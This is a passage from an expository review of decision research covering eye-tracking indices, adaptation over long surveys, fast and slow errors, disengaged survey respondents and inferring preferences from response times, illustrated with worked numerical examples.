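so it runs from −1 to +1. Suppose the choice is between $24 in 3 days and $33 in 34 days, with each amount and delay in its own box. Ann opens $24, 3 days, $33 and 34 days, in that order. She makes two integrative moves, from $24 to 3 days and from $33 to 34 days. Her move from 3 days to $33 changes both the option and the attribute, so it does not count, and her index is (2 − 0)/2 = 1. Ben opens $24, $33, 34 days and 3 days. He makes two comparative moves and one integrative move, so his index is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. If he had stopped after reading the two amounts,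 it would have been −1.

A person may read a delay and disregard it, or remember it without looking again, so where people look doesn't always show what information they use. Still, *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments*, a study of university students and local residents, found that the attributes people looked at more also tended to matter more in their choices.

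### Delays in days and in hours

Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, used hidden boxes to track 300 online participants as they made 32 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The last 16 questions repeated the first 16 with slightly different amounts. Some participants saw the delays in days and others saw them in hours (816 hours instead of 34 days, for example). Some switched format halfway through.

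Participants opened boxes an average of 8.9 times on the first question and 4.9 times on the last. There were four boxes, so 4.9 openings were still enough to read each one once. Much of the fall could therefore come from participants rereading boxes less, as we would expect if they were choosing in the same way but more efficiently. Li and colleagues accept that familiarity could explain the fall, and they rely more on the Payne index.

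The index also fell, which is harder to explain by familiarity with the screen. The estimates imply that it started at around 0.3 and dropped by a little over 0.1 during the first 16 questions. Participants were comparing options on single attributes more often, but on average they still made slightly more moves within an option than between options.

Showing delays in days or hours seems to have influenced which attribute people compared. They increasingly compared the amounts when delays were in days and the delays themselves when they were in hours, perhaps because 816 hours looks more striking than 34 days. The margins of error for the two formats overlap considerably, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that comparison increased overall.

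Participants who saw delays in hours were less patient than those who saw the same delays in days, with about half the odds of choosing the later payment. This gap did not clearly widen as participants answered more questions, and average patience did not change significantly either. But those who came to compare the amounts more also came to choose the later payment more often (correlation 0.31). Those who came to compare the delays more became slightly less patient, but that correlation (−0.07) could easily be due to chance. If some people adopt a shortcut that makes them look patient and others adopt one that makes them look impatient, the average can stay the same while many estimates of individuals' patience become misleading.

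### When extra answers make predictions worse

Economists ask long series of questions because each answer contains random error, which averages out. If people also adapt to the task, their later answers may be less relevant to what they do elsewhere. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a shopper would pay for an extra year of laptop support. Each answer has a random error of typical size s, and her answers drift by an amount b per question away from what she would pay in a shop. The typical error of the average of her first n answers is then

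√(s²/n + (b(n − 1)/2)²).

With s = €10 and b = €0.80, the error is €5.80 after three questions, €4.50 after seven and €7.90 after twenty. Without the drift, it would have fallen to €2.20 after twenty. The drift is invented, but the example shows how a researcher who asked twenty questions could reduce the error by using only the first seven answers.

Li and colleagues looked for such a turning point in data from 1,308 people who answered 20 questions about dated payments. They estimated each person's preferences from the first answer alone, then from the first two, and so on, and checked how well each estimate predicted other behaviour. They did the same with the credit scores of 417 people, and with 70 people who chose 20 times among four Dell laptops. In the table, a peak means predictions were significantly better at that point than both before and after it. A plateau means predictions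 stopped improving but did not get significantly worse.

| What the answers had to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| Twelve other choices about dated payments | Peak after 9 questions for steady discounting, 7 for extra weight on the present |
| Self-reported habits, such as smoking and repaying credit cards | Plateau from question 6 for steady discounting |
| Credit scores | Plateau from question 7 for steady discounting |
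| A choice among six laptops, made after the 20 questions | Peak after 6 questions |
| A choice among six laptops, made before the 20 questions | Peak after 3 questions |

The extra questions wasted people's time but did not clearly worsen predictions of credit scores and everyday habits. The peaks appeared only when the answers were used to predict other choices in a survey or experiment. Credit scores depend on much besides patience, so a small loss of accuracy would be hard to detect.

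A program used each person's earlier answers to choose the next question about dated payments. It tends to offer closer and closer choices, on which people make more random errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the peaks. The laptop questions did not adapt to earlier answers, and an eye-tracker also recorded what people read while answering them.

Each laptop question showed 24 pieces of information, six attributes for each of four laptops. Participants looked at 77% of them on the first question and 61% on the last, and concentrated more on a few attributes. Li and colleagues measured this concentration by how unevenly participants divided their looks among the attributes, because the Payne index can mislead in a table this large. For example, a shopper who compares all the prices and then reads everything about the cheapest laptop makes mostly integrative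 moves, even though she chose it by price.

People's apparent preferences also changed. A larger screen seemed to make a laptop more attractive over the first eight questions, but this advantage disappeared when the analysis included later answers. Each person later picked one laptop from the set of six. Predictions based on the first six answers gave that laptop an average probability of 69%, compared with 17% for guessing. Adding the remaining 14 answers made the predictions worse, partly because people's attention became more concentrated.

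All 70 participants saw the questions in the same order, so questions 7 to 20 may have been less useful. Early answers also best predicted a choice that people made after all 20 questions, which is odd because they should have been most adapted by then. Li and colleagues suggest that people decided differently in the final choice because it offered more laptops and was much more likely to count for payment. That is plausible, but it means the adaptation may have been quite specific to choices among four laptops.

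### More consistent, but no closer to expected value

People can become more consistent either by deciding what they want or by adopting a simple rule, so it matters whether their later choices reflect their preferences or the rule.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, examined the choices of 155 people who saw 50 pairs of lotteries four times each. In their first experiment, both lotteries in a pair had the same three possible prizes and differed only in the chances. For example:

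- Lottery A pays £1 with probability 1/8, £3 with probability 6/8 and £5 with probability 1/8.
- Lottery B pays £1 with probability 2/8, £3 with probability 2/8 and £5 with probability 4/8.

B has the higher expected value, at £3.50 compared with £3. Someone who just avoids the higher chance of the worst prize takes A.

People made the same choice on about 81% of the repeated pairs, and they became more consistent as the experiment went on. Repeating the questions in the same order made no difference, which suggests that carry-over between questions was not a major source of inconsistency here. Between the first and last rounds, agreement with expected value fell by about five percentage points, while agreement with the rule of avoiding the higher chance of the worst prize rose by about seven.

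This does not prove that people switched to a shortcut, because someone with a steady dislike of risk who made fewer careless errors over time would also choose A more often. Spicer and colleagues partly tested this alternative by estimating how each person valued money and checking whether choices came to fit expected utility better. The fit improved so little that the change could be due to chance. Growing reliance on a simple rule is therefore a reasonable explanation, though the researchers point out that people might instead have applied an existing rule more reliably.

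In a second experiment, 28 people made choices between a wider range of lotteries 12 times over three days. Their choices again became more consistent but no closer to expected value. Unlike in the first experiment, their choices did not increasingly fit the rule about the chance of the worst prize. Instead, they chose the lottery with the higher worst prize more often, by about three points over the 12 rounds. The changes in both experiments make people look more cautious, and Spicer and colleagues suggest that people first compare the worst prizes and consider the chances only when those prizes are equal. With so few participants and about a dozen rules to test, a change of three points is weak evidence for any particular rule.

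### When errors are fast and when they are slow

Response times can help detect a shortcut if the researcher knows when it gives the wrong answer. *Fast or Rational?* (Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer, 2014) used a game in which people tend to follow a simple rule of repeating a choice that won and abandoning one that lost.

The game has two urns of six balls each, in one of two equally likely arrangements. In the first, the right urn has six black balls and the left has four black and two white. In the second, the right urn has six white balls and the left has two black and four white. A player draws a ball from one urn, puts it back and draws again from either urn. Each black ball earns her money.

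If her first ball comes from the right urn, its colour reveals the arrangement. She should stay with the right urn after a black ball and switch after a white one, as she would under the simple rule. If her first ball comes from the left urn, the simple rule leads to the wrong choice after either colour. After a black ball, the first arrangement has a probability of 2/3. The right urn then gives her a 67% chance of another black ball, compared with 56% for the left, so she should switch even though she won. After a white ball, she should stay, because the left urn gives her a 44% chance of a black ball and the right only 33%.

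Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer assume that a fast, automatic process makes some choices and a slower, deliberate one makes the rest. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024) present a general version of the model in *Errors, Fast and Slow*. Both processes make mistakes, but the automatic one follows its rule more reliably than the deliberate one finds the right answer.

Suppose each process decides half of all choices. The automatic process takes 2 seconds and follows its rule 90% of the time, while deliberation takes 6 seconds and finds the right answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 choices of each kind, we would expect:

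| Situation and answer | From the automatic process | From deliberation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is right, correct answer | 45 | 40 | 3.9 s |
| Rule is right, error | 5 | 10 | 4.7 s |
| Rule is wrong, correct answer | 5 | 40 | 5.6 s |
| Rule is wrong, error | 45 | 10 | 2.7 s |

When the rule is wrong, errors are fast because most of them come from following it. When the rule is right, errors are slow because most of them come from deliberation, which follows its favoured answer less reliably than the automatic process does. If the two processes were equally reliable, each following its favoured answer 80% of the time, for example, errors and correct answers would take equally long whenever the rule was right.

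Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer confirmed both predictions in their experiment. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tested them on 31 tasks from earlier studies, none of which was designed to test the model. Errors were significantly faster in 23 tasks when the rule was wrong, and significantly slower in 26 when it was right, at the 5% level. Most of the tasks came from psychology, such as naming the colour of a word that spells another colour. Only one involved choosing between options of different value, and in that task errors were not significantly faster when the rule was wrong.

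These patterns are good evidence of an automatic pull towards one answer, but a single process could also produce them. In the drift diffusion model, errors are fast when the wrong answer has a head start and slow when the right one does. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani object that such models fit the pattern only after the fact. But a researcher who knows that a win draws people back to the same urn can predict which answer will have the head start.

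To study practice, an experimenter could mix questions where a suspected shortcut gives the right answer with questions where it gives the wrong one. If errors on the second kind become fast relative to correct answers late in the session, people have probably come to rely on the shortcut. This test is harder to apply to preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani define "correct" as the option a person would usually choose by deliberating, but for a student who always took the cheaper holiday in Rubinstein's questionnaire, the researcher is still trying to find out which option that is.

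### Choosing whether to think

A person may also save time by answering some questions without deliberating. In *The Dual-Process Drift Diffusion Model* (Caplin and Martin, 2015), a person in effect first chooses whether to think. Some of her decisions are automatic, and she makes the others only after gathering enough evidence to reach a threshold of confidence.

Suppose a chooser earns $1 for a correct answer. Thinking makes her right 90% of the time but takes effort she values at 20 cents. If she would be right 60% of the time using only what she already knows, thinking raises her expected earnings by 30 cents and is worthwhile. If she would be right 75% of the time, thinking adds only 15 cents, so she should answer at once. Better prior information therefore makes automatic answers more common and more accurate. Caplin and Martin found this in a simple experiment, although automatic decisions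 were still much worse than considered ones.

Decision times in their experiment had two peaks, as we would expect from a mixture of automatic and considered choices. Practice could change the mixture. If automatic answers take 2 seconds and considered ones 10, raising the share of automatic answers from 20% to 70% cuts the average from 8.4 seconds to 4.4, even though neither kind of answer gets faster. A researcher who looks only at the average might conclude that people had learned to think almost twice as fast. In the full distribution, the quick peak would grow and the slow one would shrink. If people were just doing the same thing faster, the whole distribution would shift towards shorter times.

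Response times can also have two peaks because some questions are much easier than others, or because some people are much quicker. To attribute the change to practice, the researcher would have to compare the same people on equally difficult questions early and late in the session.

### What people can safely ignore

A shortcut is efficient if it leaves out only information that would not have changed the choice. Li and colleagues' example is an experiment by Kable and Glimcher in which people made 144 choices between $20 now and a larger payment later. The $20 never changed, so participants didn't need to keep reading it. They could choose by looking only at how much they would earn for each day of waiting.

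For some people, a rule of this kind loses nothing. Take someone who values a payment of Y dollars after τ days at Y/(1 + ατ), the formula that Chabris and colleagues used. She should wait if Y/(1 + ατ) > 20, which rearranges to

(Y − 20)/τ > 20α.

If α is 0.01, she should wait whenever waiting earns her more than 20 cents a day. This rule is faster than valuing each payment separately and gives the same choices. Her quick answer to the hundredth question is as informative about α as her slow answer to the first.

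But the 20-cent rule is right only when the alternative is $20 now. If she could have $60 now, she should ask for at least 60 cents a day. If she kept using the old rule, she would wait 50 days for $75, because the extra $15 comes to 30 cents a day. Yet that $75 is worth only $50 to her today. A researcher who estimated her patience from this choice would greatly overestimate it.

People could safely ignore less in the laptop questions, because all six attributes varied. Someone who cares only about price loses nothing by skipping the other attributes. But if someone who skips them would pay extra for a larger screen in a shop, where she chooses once and has time to look around, her later answers hide part of what she wants. Late answers in a long survey might still predict frequent purchases, such as weekly shopping, better than early ones do, though Li and colleagues' studies didn't test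 this. They imagine a shopper who at first weighs price against quality and eventually buys organic food whenever it costs less than 50% more.

Researchers can check what people have stopped reading by occasionally changing a detail that had stayed constant. After a long run of questions with an immediate payment of $20, they could raise it to $60. Someone who still considers both payments should notice the change, demand more for waiting, and probably take longer to answer. Someone who no longer looks at the immediate payment will keep applying the 20-cent rule and answer as quickly as before.

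## Telling disengaged answers from efficient ones

A three-second answer can come from someone who has learned what to ignore or from someone who has stopped reading. The difference matters in stated-preference surveys, often called discrete choice experiments, where people make a series of hypothetical choices between options described by attributes such as price and quality. Transport planners use the answers to estimate what an hour saved on a new road is worth. Many respondents belong to online panels that reward them for each completed survey, and no interviewer is there to slow them down.

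### Predictable choices and random ones

These answers are not right or wrong, so researchers look at how well a person's choices follow from what the options offer. In the logit model, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = e^(λV(A)) / (e^(λV(A)) + e^(λV(B))).

V is the measured value of an option, the weighted sum of its attributes. λ is the scale parameter, the weight of measured value relative to random noise. If A is worth one unit more than B, a person chooses A 88% of the time when λ is 2, 62% when λ is 0.5, and 50% when λ is zero.

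Response times should fall during a survey whether people are losing interest or learning, but their scale should fall if they are losing interest and stay the same or rise if they are learning. Someone who still cares but lowers her boundary will look much like someone losing interest, because her choices also become faster and more random.

The choices reveal only the product of λ and the weights, so someone who cares twice as much about every attribute looks the same as someone whose choices are half as noisy. A high scale may therefore reflect strong preferences as well as close attention. Willingness to pay avoids this problem because it is a ratio of two weights, so λ cancels. If a minute of travel has a weight of −0.05 and a dollar has a weight of −0.25, a person will pay 20 cents to save a minute whatever her scale. Extra noise alone makes the estimate of this ratio less precise but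 does not change the ratio itself. If a respondent stops looking at prices, however, the ratio can change.

### Do long surveys tire people out?

Many researchers keep their surveys short because of a 1994 paper by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly. Their respondents made up to 16 choices, and scale fell significantly over the sequence, which they attributed to fatigue. Daly re-examined the question with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which analysed five transport surveys with 8 to 16 questions each. Every respondent saw the questions in a random order, so a fall in scale could not come from harder questions appearing later. The table gives the scale in four of the surveys, relative to a value of 1 for the first question.

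| Survey and group | Questions | Scale halfway | Scale at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 8 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 8 | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 15 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 8 | 2.06 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 8 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
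| Sydney non-commuters | 16 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, but only one group ended below where it started. The rise in the third Atlanta sample is statistically significant. With a scale of 1.23, someone who picked the better option 70% of the time on the first question would pick it 74% of the time on the eighth.

The drop among Danish non-commuters happened between the first and second questions, which is too early for fatigue to explain it. On the first question, people strongly favoured the option on the left, and travel time had no significant effect on their choices. Their choices were easy to predict, but only from the position of the options. A high scale can therefore come from people who have hardly considered the options.

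Hess and colleagues suggest that Bradley and Daly's unusual design may have bored people. Each respondent received nine options, which reappeared in new pairs until the researchers could rank them all. The later surveys do not rule out fatigue elsewhere. Hess and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Savage and Waldman in which answer quality declined among online respondents but not among postal ones.

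Adjusting for changes in scale made almost no difference to willingness to pay. In the third Atlanta sample, the value of an hour saved went from $8.12 to $8.09. This is not very surprising, since willingness to pay is a ratio of weights and scale cancels out. When Hess and colleagues let the weights vary between questions, some estimates of willingness to pay changed substantially, although most of the variation looked random.

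The average could also stay steady while some people learn and others tire. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, looked for such differences among 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each person chose 16 times between doing nothing and two schemes to save rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. The schemes differed in how many species they would save and how much tax they would cost. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many people kept the same preferences and scale across the first eight questions, the next four and the last four.

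About two thirds of respondents were stable throughout. Roughly a fifth changed both early and late, and the rest changed at only one of these points. Campbell and colleagues call the early changes learning and the late ones fatigue, but these labels are based mainly on when the changes happened. People whose preferences changed late became more sensitive to cost and no longer put a clear value on saving fish. They may have been tired, or they may have adopted the rule of choosing the cheapest scheme. Among people whose scale changed, choices were less predictable in the middle than at the start but seem to have become more predictable again at the end, which is hard to explain by fatigue.

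Allowing for these groups changed the results more than it did in the transport surveys. Typical willingness to pay to save one species rose from about €25 to about €40. This analysis did not use response times, which might have helped show whether the people who ignored the fish were choosing by price or just clicking.

### Faster, but still slower on hard questions

In *Response-times and subjective complexity of food choices*, Atzori, Pellegrini and colleagues (2021) timed 2,855 people in Italy, Germany and the UK as they made ten choices about hot-dog sausages. Each question offered two products and the option of buying neither. Each product had eight listed attributes, such as price, origin and preservatives. The median response time was 12.5 seconds. People took about 8% less time on each question than on the one before, so the tenth took a little under half as long as the first.

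If people had simply stopped paying attention, their times should not have depended much on the products. Atzori and colleagues estimated each person's preferences and used them to predict the probability of each answer. They then measured the complexity of a question by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three probabilities. H is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when all three are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 0.58. People in Germany and the UK took an estimated 24% longer when H was 1 than when it was 0, and Italians took 12% longer. Going from 0.58 to 1 would add about 9% in Germany and the UK.

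The rise in average response time with complexity is good evidence that many people were still comparing the products, but it doesn't show that any particular respondent was. The average could still have risen if a tenth of the sample had been clicking at random.

"Neither" answers were about 35% faster than other answers. A respondent may reject both products at a glance because they cost too much, or she may choose "neither" because it takes the least effort. Other differences in speed had little to do with the choice itself. People aged over 65 took about 50% longer than those under 35, and phone and tablet users took about 8% longer than people at computers. Respondents from one of the two survey companies were about 10% faster than those from the other, perhaps because they had more experience with such surveys.

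### Rapid guessing and cut-off times

Researchers in educational testing have a well-developed method for finding people who are not trying. Welling traces it to a 1997 paper by Schnipke and Scrams, which distinguishes solution behaviour, where a student reads a question and tries to answer it, from rapid guessing, where she picks an answer almost at once. The testing organisation NWEA defines a rapid guess as an answer given too fast for the student to have understood the question. NWEA's *What happens when test takers disengage* (2019) cites a break in accuracy between answers faster than a minimum time and slower ones as evidence that guessing is a different process.

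The recorded times are then a mixture. If g is the share of guesses, the distribution of times is

f(t) = g·r(t) + (1 − g)·s(t),

where r(t) is the distribution for rapid guesses and s(t) the one for effortful answers. When the two are far apart, a graph of the times has two peaks, and a researcher can put the cut-off in the dip between them. Another method puts it at the time when accuracy rises above chance. Wise (2019), in *An information-based approach to identifying rapid-guessing thresholds*, describes both kinds of method as common but considers them limited. A simpler approach is to use a fixed share of the average time on each question, such as 10%.

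Suppose 100 students answer a question with four options. Twenty guess and have a 25% chance of being right, while 80 try and have a 75% chance. A cut-off of three seconds catches 18 of the guessers and 4 of the students who tried. Average accuracy is 34% among the fast answers and 74% among the rest. The researcher can work backwards from these figures. If effortful answers are right 75% of the time at any speed, the share of guesses among the fast answers is

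(0.75 − 0.34)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.82,

which matches 18 out of 22.

Wise (2017), in *Rapid-guessing behavior*, treats very short times as a sign of disengagement whether or not much depends on the test. This assumption is riskier in a preference survey, because the researcher has no accuracy rate to check the cut-off against, and the questions look alike, so people need to read less each time. Unlike a student who has to read each new algebra problem, a respondent on her tenth pair of sausages already knows where to find the price.

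A single cut-off can therefore discard engaged answers and keep disengaged ones. Suppose a researcher discards every answer that takes less than six seconds, and that engaged people speed up by 8% per question, as in the sausage survey. Ben is a quick reader who takes 10 seconds on the first question. By the eighth he needs only about 5.6 seconds, so the researcher discards his last three answers, although he is reading as carefully as before. Ann starts at 24 seconds and would normally take about 13 on the eighth question. Instead she looks at her phone for a few seconds, then clicks without reading. This takes seven seconds in all, so the researcher keeps her answer.

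Lowering the cut-off to one second would avoid flagging Ben, but it would flag only people who answer almost instantly. Raising it to eight seconds would flag Ann and more of Ben's answers. The cut-off would also discard most of the two-second answers that Agranov and Ortoleva's students gave to immediately repeated questions, although many of those students had made up their minds a few seconds earlier.

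### Are the fast answers more random?

*Are Fast Responses More Random* (Börger, 2016) reports that longer response times were associated with less random choices in a UK survey about the effects of an offshore wind farm. Respondents who took longer also reported considering more of the attributes. Beyond some point, however, longer times were associated with more random choices, perhaps because very slow respondents were doing something else. Willingness to pay did not change systematically with response time, but estimates were more precise when respondents took longer.

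In a Danish survey about honey, by contrast, the slowest respondents made noisier choices than the fastest. Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018), in *The link between response time and preference, variance and processing heterogeneity*, analysed 592 members of an online panel who each made 12 choices in 2010. The fastest fifth took an average of 2.5 minutes over all 12 choices, or about 13 seconds each, and the slowest fifth took 9.4 minutes. An estimated 28% of the slowest fifth belonged to groups with a low scale, meaning noisier choices, compared with 19% of the fastest fifth.

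The results need not conflict. Most people already know what kind of honey they like, so they can answer quickly and consistently, but few have had to weigh up the effects of a wind farm. The slow Danish respondents may also have been distracted or found the options almost equally good. Some may have cared less about honey, since the logit model cannot distinguish weak preferences from noise.

Estimates of randomness also depend on how much preferences can vary in the model. When Campbell and colleagues assumed that everyone had the same preferences, 27% of respondents appeared to choose at random. Models that allowed three types of preference fitted much better. A person who loves expensive local honey will look random in a model that predicts she will buy cheap Danish honey. A researcher who removed everyone with a low scale might therefore remove people with unusual tastes.

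The fast and slow groups also differed in what they would pay, in Danish kroner (DKK) per jar:

| Attribute | Fastest fifth | Slowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Danish instead of non-European | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Local instead of non-European | 27.2 | 18.8 |
| From elsewhere in Europe instead of non-European | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Organic | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Dropping the fastest fifth of respondents would lower the average premium for Danish honey from about 27.7 to 26.8 DKK, while dropping the slowest fifth would raise it to about 28.7. These averages use each person's original estimate, so refitting the model without the dropped respondents could give somewhat different figures. A change of 3 or 4% is small, but its direction depends on which group the researcher decides to distrust.

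The quick Danes may have overstated what they would pay, or they may have chosen faster because they liked Danish honey more. The first explanation has some support from studies by Cook and others, cited by Atzori and colleagues, in which people who had a night to think reported a willingness to pay that was 40% lower on average. But a night to think also lets people consult their families and look at their budgets, so it is quite different from taking 47 seconds instead of 13 to choose a honey.

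Campbell and colleagues do not recommend removing respondents by speed. In an earlier survey of anglers, they tried to identify fast and slow respondents and found no good reason to drop either group. Instead, their models let the mix of preferences, noise and decision rules differ between fast and slow groups. This keeps both quick experts and careless respondents in the data, but it does not show for certain who is an expert and who is careless.

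### Checks to build into the survey

Researchers can add questions that help separate the possible reasons for a fast answer. The simplest kind offers a dominated option, which is worse than the alternative in some respect and better in none. Suppose 10% of respondents click at random, and the others choose the dominated option 2% of the time by mistake. Out of 1,000 people, 50 random clickers and 18 engaged people will fail, so about 74% of those who fail are disengaged. If an engaged person's mistakes are independent, about 99% of those who fail two such questions are disengaged.

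Passing a question with one clearly better option is weaker evidence than failing it, since half of random clickers pass one such question and a quarter pass two. People who look only at prices also pass whenever the better option is cheaper. The researcher could identify some of these people by giving both options the same price and making one worse in another respect. Each of these questions lengthens the survey and reveals almost nothing about what engaged people want.

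Repeated questions test whether a person gives the same answer twice. The researcher should swap the positions of the options, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent. She should also avoid close choices, which engaged people often reverse, and put other questions between the two repeats, so that people are less likely to switch on purpose.

Changing one attribute and observing a person's choices and response times can show whether she is still using that attribute. Börjesson and Fosgerau (2015), in *Response Time Patterns in a Stated Choice Experiment*, found that response times varied with both the travel times and the costs on offer, but in different ways. The response times of someone who has stopped reading should not depend on either attribute. The change must be large, because a small one may not alter even an attentive person's choice.

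Finally, the researcher can compare each response time with that person's usual time on similar questions at that stage of the survey. In the earlier example, Ben's answers of about five seconds were normal for him, while Ann's seven seconds were about half her usual time. A sudden drop is more suspicious than a gradual one, but it can also mean that the person has discovered a rule or met an easy question. The comparison fails for people who were disengaged from the start, because their usual time is already too short.

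Automated answers weaken all of these checks. A program can wait any length of time before it clicks, and a modern language model can avoid dominated options and respond to price changes. Plausible times and consistent answers therefore do not prove that a person took the survey.

### Three people who each take four seconds

Carla, David and Emma are taking a survey about train journeys, and by the tenth question each answers in four seconds. Carla values her time at 25 pence a minute and has become quick at comparing trains. David always chooses the cheaper train. Emma has lost interest and clicks the option on the left. The table shows the fare of the train each person chooses when the researcher adds some checks.

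| Option on the left | Option on the right | Carla | David | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20, 60 minutes | £14, 90 minutes | £20 | £14 | £20 |
| £14, 90 minutes | £20, 60 minutes | £20 | £14 | £14 |
| £20, 60 minutes | £14, 70 minutes | £14 | £14 | £20 |
| £24, 75 minutes | £20, 60 minutes | £20 | £20 | £24 |

In the first question, Carla and Emma both choose to pay £6 more to save 30 minutes, which are worth £7.50 to Carla. When the researcher swaps the positions of the two trains, Carla stays with the faster one and Emma changes to the slower one. In the third question, the cheaper train takes 70 minutes, so paying £6 more would save Carla ten minutes, worth £2.50 to her, and she switches to the cheaper train. In the last question, Emma chooses a train that is both slower and more expensive.

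Their earlier times also help tell them apart. Carla's fell gradually from 12 seconds. David's fell from nine seconds to four within three questions, when he settled on his rule. Emma's stayed at about 12 seconds through the seventh question and then dropped at once to four. The researcher could reasonably keep her first seven answers and discard the rest.

David is harder to judge because he passed the dominated question and answered consistently, but may have stopped reading the travel times. His choices so far imply that he values half an hour at less than £6. The researcher could offer him a choice between the £20 train that takes an hour and a £14 train that takes four hours. If he pauses and pays the extra £6, he was still reading the times and was not willing to pay £6 for half an hour. If he takes the £14 train in four seconds, he either puts a very low value on his time or has not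 noticed the three extra hours. Asking him afterwards how long the £14 train took would help the researcher tell which.

A five-second cut-off would have discarded all three people's late answers, while a three-second cut-off would have kept them.

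## Estimating preferences from choices and times together

After dealing with careless answers, researchers can use the remaining response times to learn what people want. Konovalov and Krajbich ranked people by patience and loss aversion from response times alone, but most data sets also record choices, and the two together can answer questions that neither can answer alone.

### When the more frequent choice is not the preferred one

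Suppose a woman buys either tea or coffee every morning. On 60% of mornings she prefers tea by 1 unit of utility, and on the other 40% she prefers coffee by 2 units. Coffee is therefore worth 0.2 units more to her on average (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), yet she buys tea more often. A café that could stock only one drink for her, and chose it by counting her purchases, would stock tea even though coffee would give her more utility on average.

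Economists usually rule out such cases by assuming that the random part of utility is symmetric, as in the logit model. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that nobody can check this assumption from choices, because nobody observes utility directly. Without some assumption about the noise, choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences, and the wrong assumption can determine the result. They cite a study of risky choices in which expected utility theory did worse than its rivals when the noise was assumed to be the same for every question, but just as well when the noise could vary.

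Response times help if people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. The woman should then order coffee quickly on the mornings when she craves it, and take longer over tea. Let p be the share of choices that go to option x, and let F(x)(t) be the share of those x choices that she makes within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

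F(y)(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F(x)(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler condition, which is that at every moment she must have made at least as many x choices as y choices. The table covers 100 mornings, with tea bought on 60 and coffee on 40, and shows two possible patterns for the coffee.

| Time since reaching the counter | Tea orders so far | Coffee orders so far, quick pattern | Coffee orders so far, ordinary pattern |
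|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 s | 15 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 s | 40 | 37 | 28 |
| 8 s | 60 | 40 | 40 |

In the ordinary pattern, coffee orders never outnumber tea orders at any time cutoff, so she prefers tea, even though her coffee orders are slightly faster (30% take two seconds or less, compared with 25% of her tea orders). In the quick pattern, 28 coffee orders and 15 tea orders take two seconds or less. She may still prefer tea on average, but we can no longer safely conclude that from her buying it 60 times out of 100.

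The proof uses a standard formula for an average. If D is the utility of x minus that of y on a given occasion,

average D = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > d) − P(D < −d)] dd.

She chooses within t seconds exactly when the difference exceeds some size d in either direction. If x is ahead at every t, the bracket is never negative, so the average isn't either. The researcher needs to know only that response time falls in the same way for both options as the difference grows, not how quickly it falls.

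Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that data from the drift diffusion model always pass this test if the starting point is neutral, as do data from logit models in which larger utility differences give faster choices. Real data pass less often. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), applied the test to an earlier experiment, in which slightly more than 60% of the choices revealed a preference. Later work applied the test to the Allais paradox and concluded that the inconsistent choices come from preferences, not noise. Rubinstein had argued this on weaker evidence, that inconsistent people were no faster than consistent ones.

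A head start can still mislead the researcher. The lottery chooser described earlier prefers the risky lottery but starts halfway to the safe boundary. She chooses the safe lottery 54% of the time, and much faster than she chooses the risky one. The test wrongly identifies the safe lottery as her preference because the link between utility and time differs between the two options.

A researcher who assumes symmetric noise can also use response times to rank two options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose people choose z over x with probability p. The researcher finds the time within which they make the fastest (1 − p)/p of their z choices, which is the fastest quarter for p = 0.8 and the fastest two thirds for p = 0.6. With symmetric noise, the difference was more than twice its average in these choices, so a longer time means a smaller average difference. If this time is 3 seconds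 for z against x and 2 seconds for z against y, then x is closer to z and therefore better than y. Comparing mean or median times would not be reliable. If the noise also has the same distribution in every pair, the researcher can predict how often people would choose x over y.

### Correcting for personal speed

The test above concerns one person or one population. Comparing groups is harder because some people are slow at everything. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, set out what a researcher has to assume for each kind of comparison. They call the link from strength of preference to response time the chronometric function. A researcher who knew this function exactly could recover the whole distribution of preferences from choices and times. A researcher who knows only that the function is the same for both groups and both answers can sometimes tell which group is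 happier on average.

Benkert and colleagues make the groups comparable by dividing each person's response time by their time on a baseline question, such as marital status. If Ann takes 2 seconds on the baseline question and 6 on the main one, her ratio is 3. If Ben takes 5 and 10 seconds, his ratio is 2, so he probably has the stronger preference even though he took longer on the main question. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead includes a term for personal speed in its model of how 30 people compared mobile phone contracts.

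Neither correction works when the main question is harder for some people than for others. Suppose Ann and Ben both state their marital status in 2 seconds and both slightly prefer the same pension plan. Ann knows how pensions work and answers in 10 seconds, while Ben takes 20 because he has to work out the terms. His ratio is twice hers, so he looks closer to indifference. If he instead gives up on the terms and guesses after 4 seconds, as people do in Gonçalves's model, he looks surer than she does.

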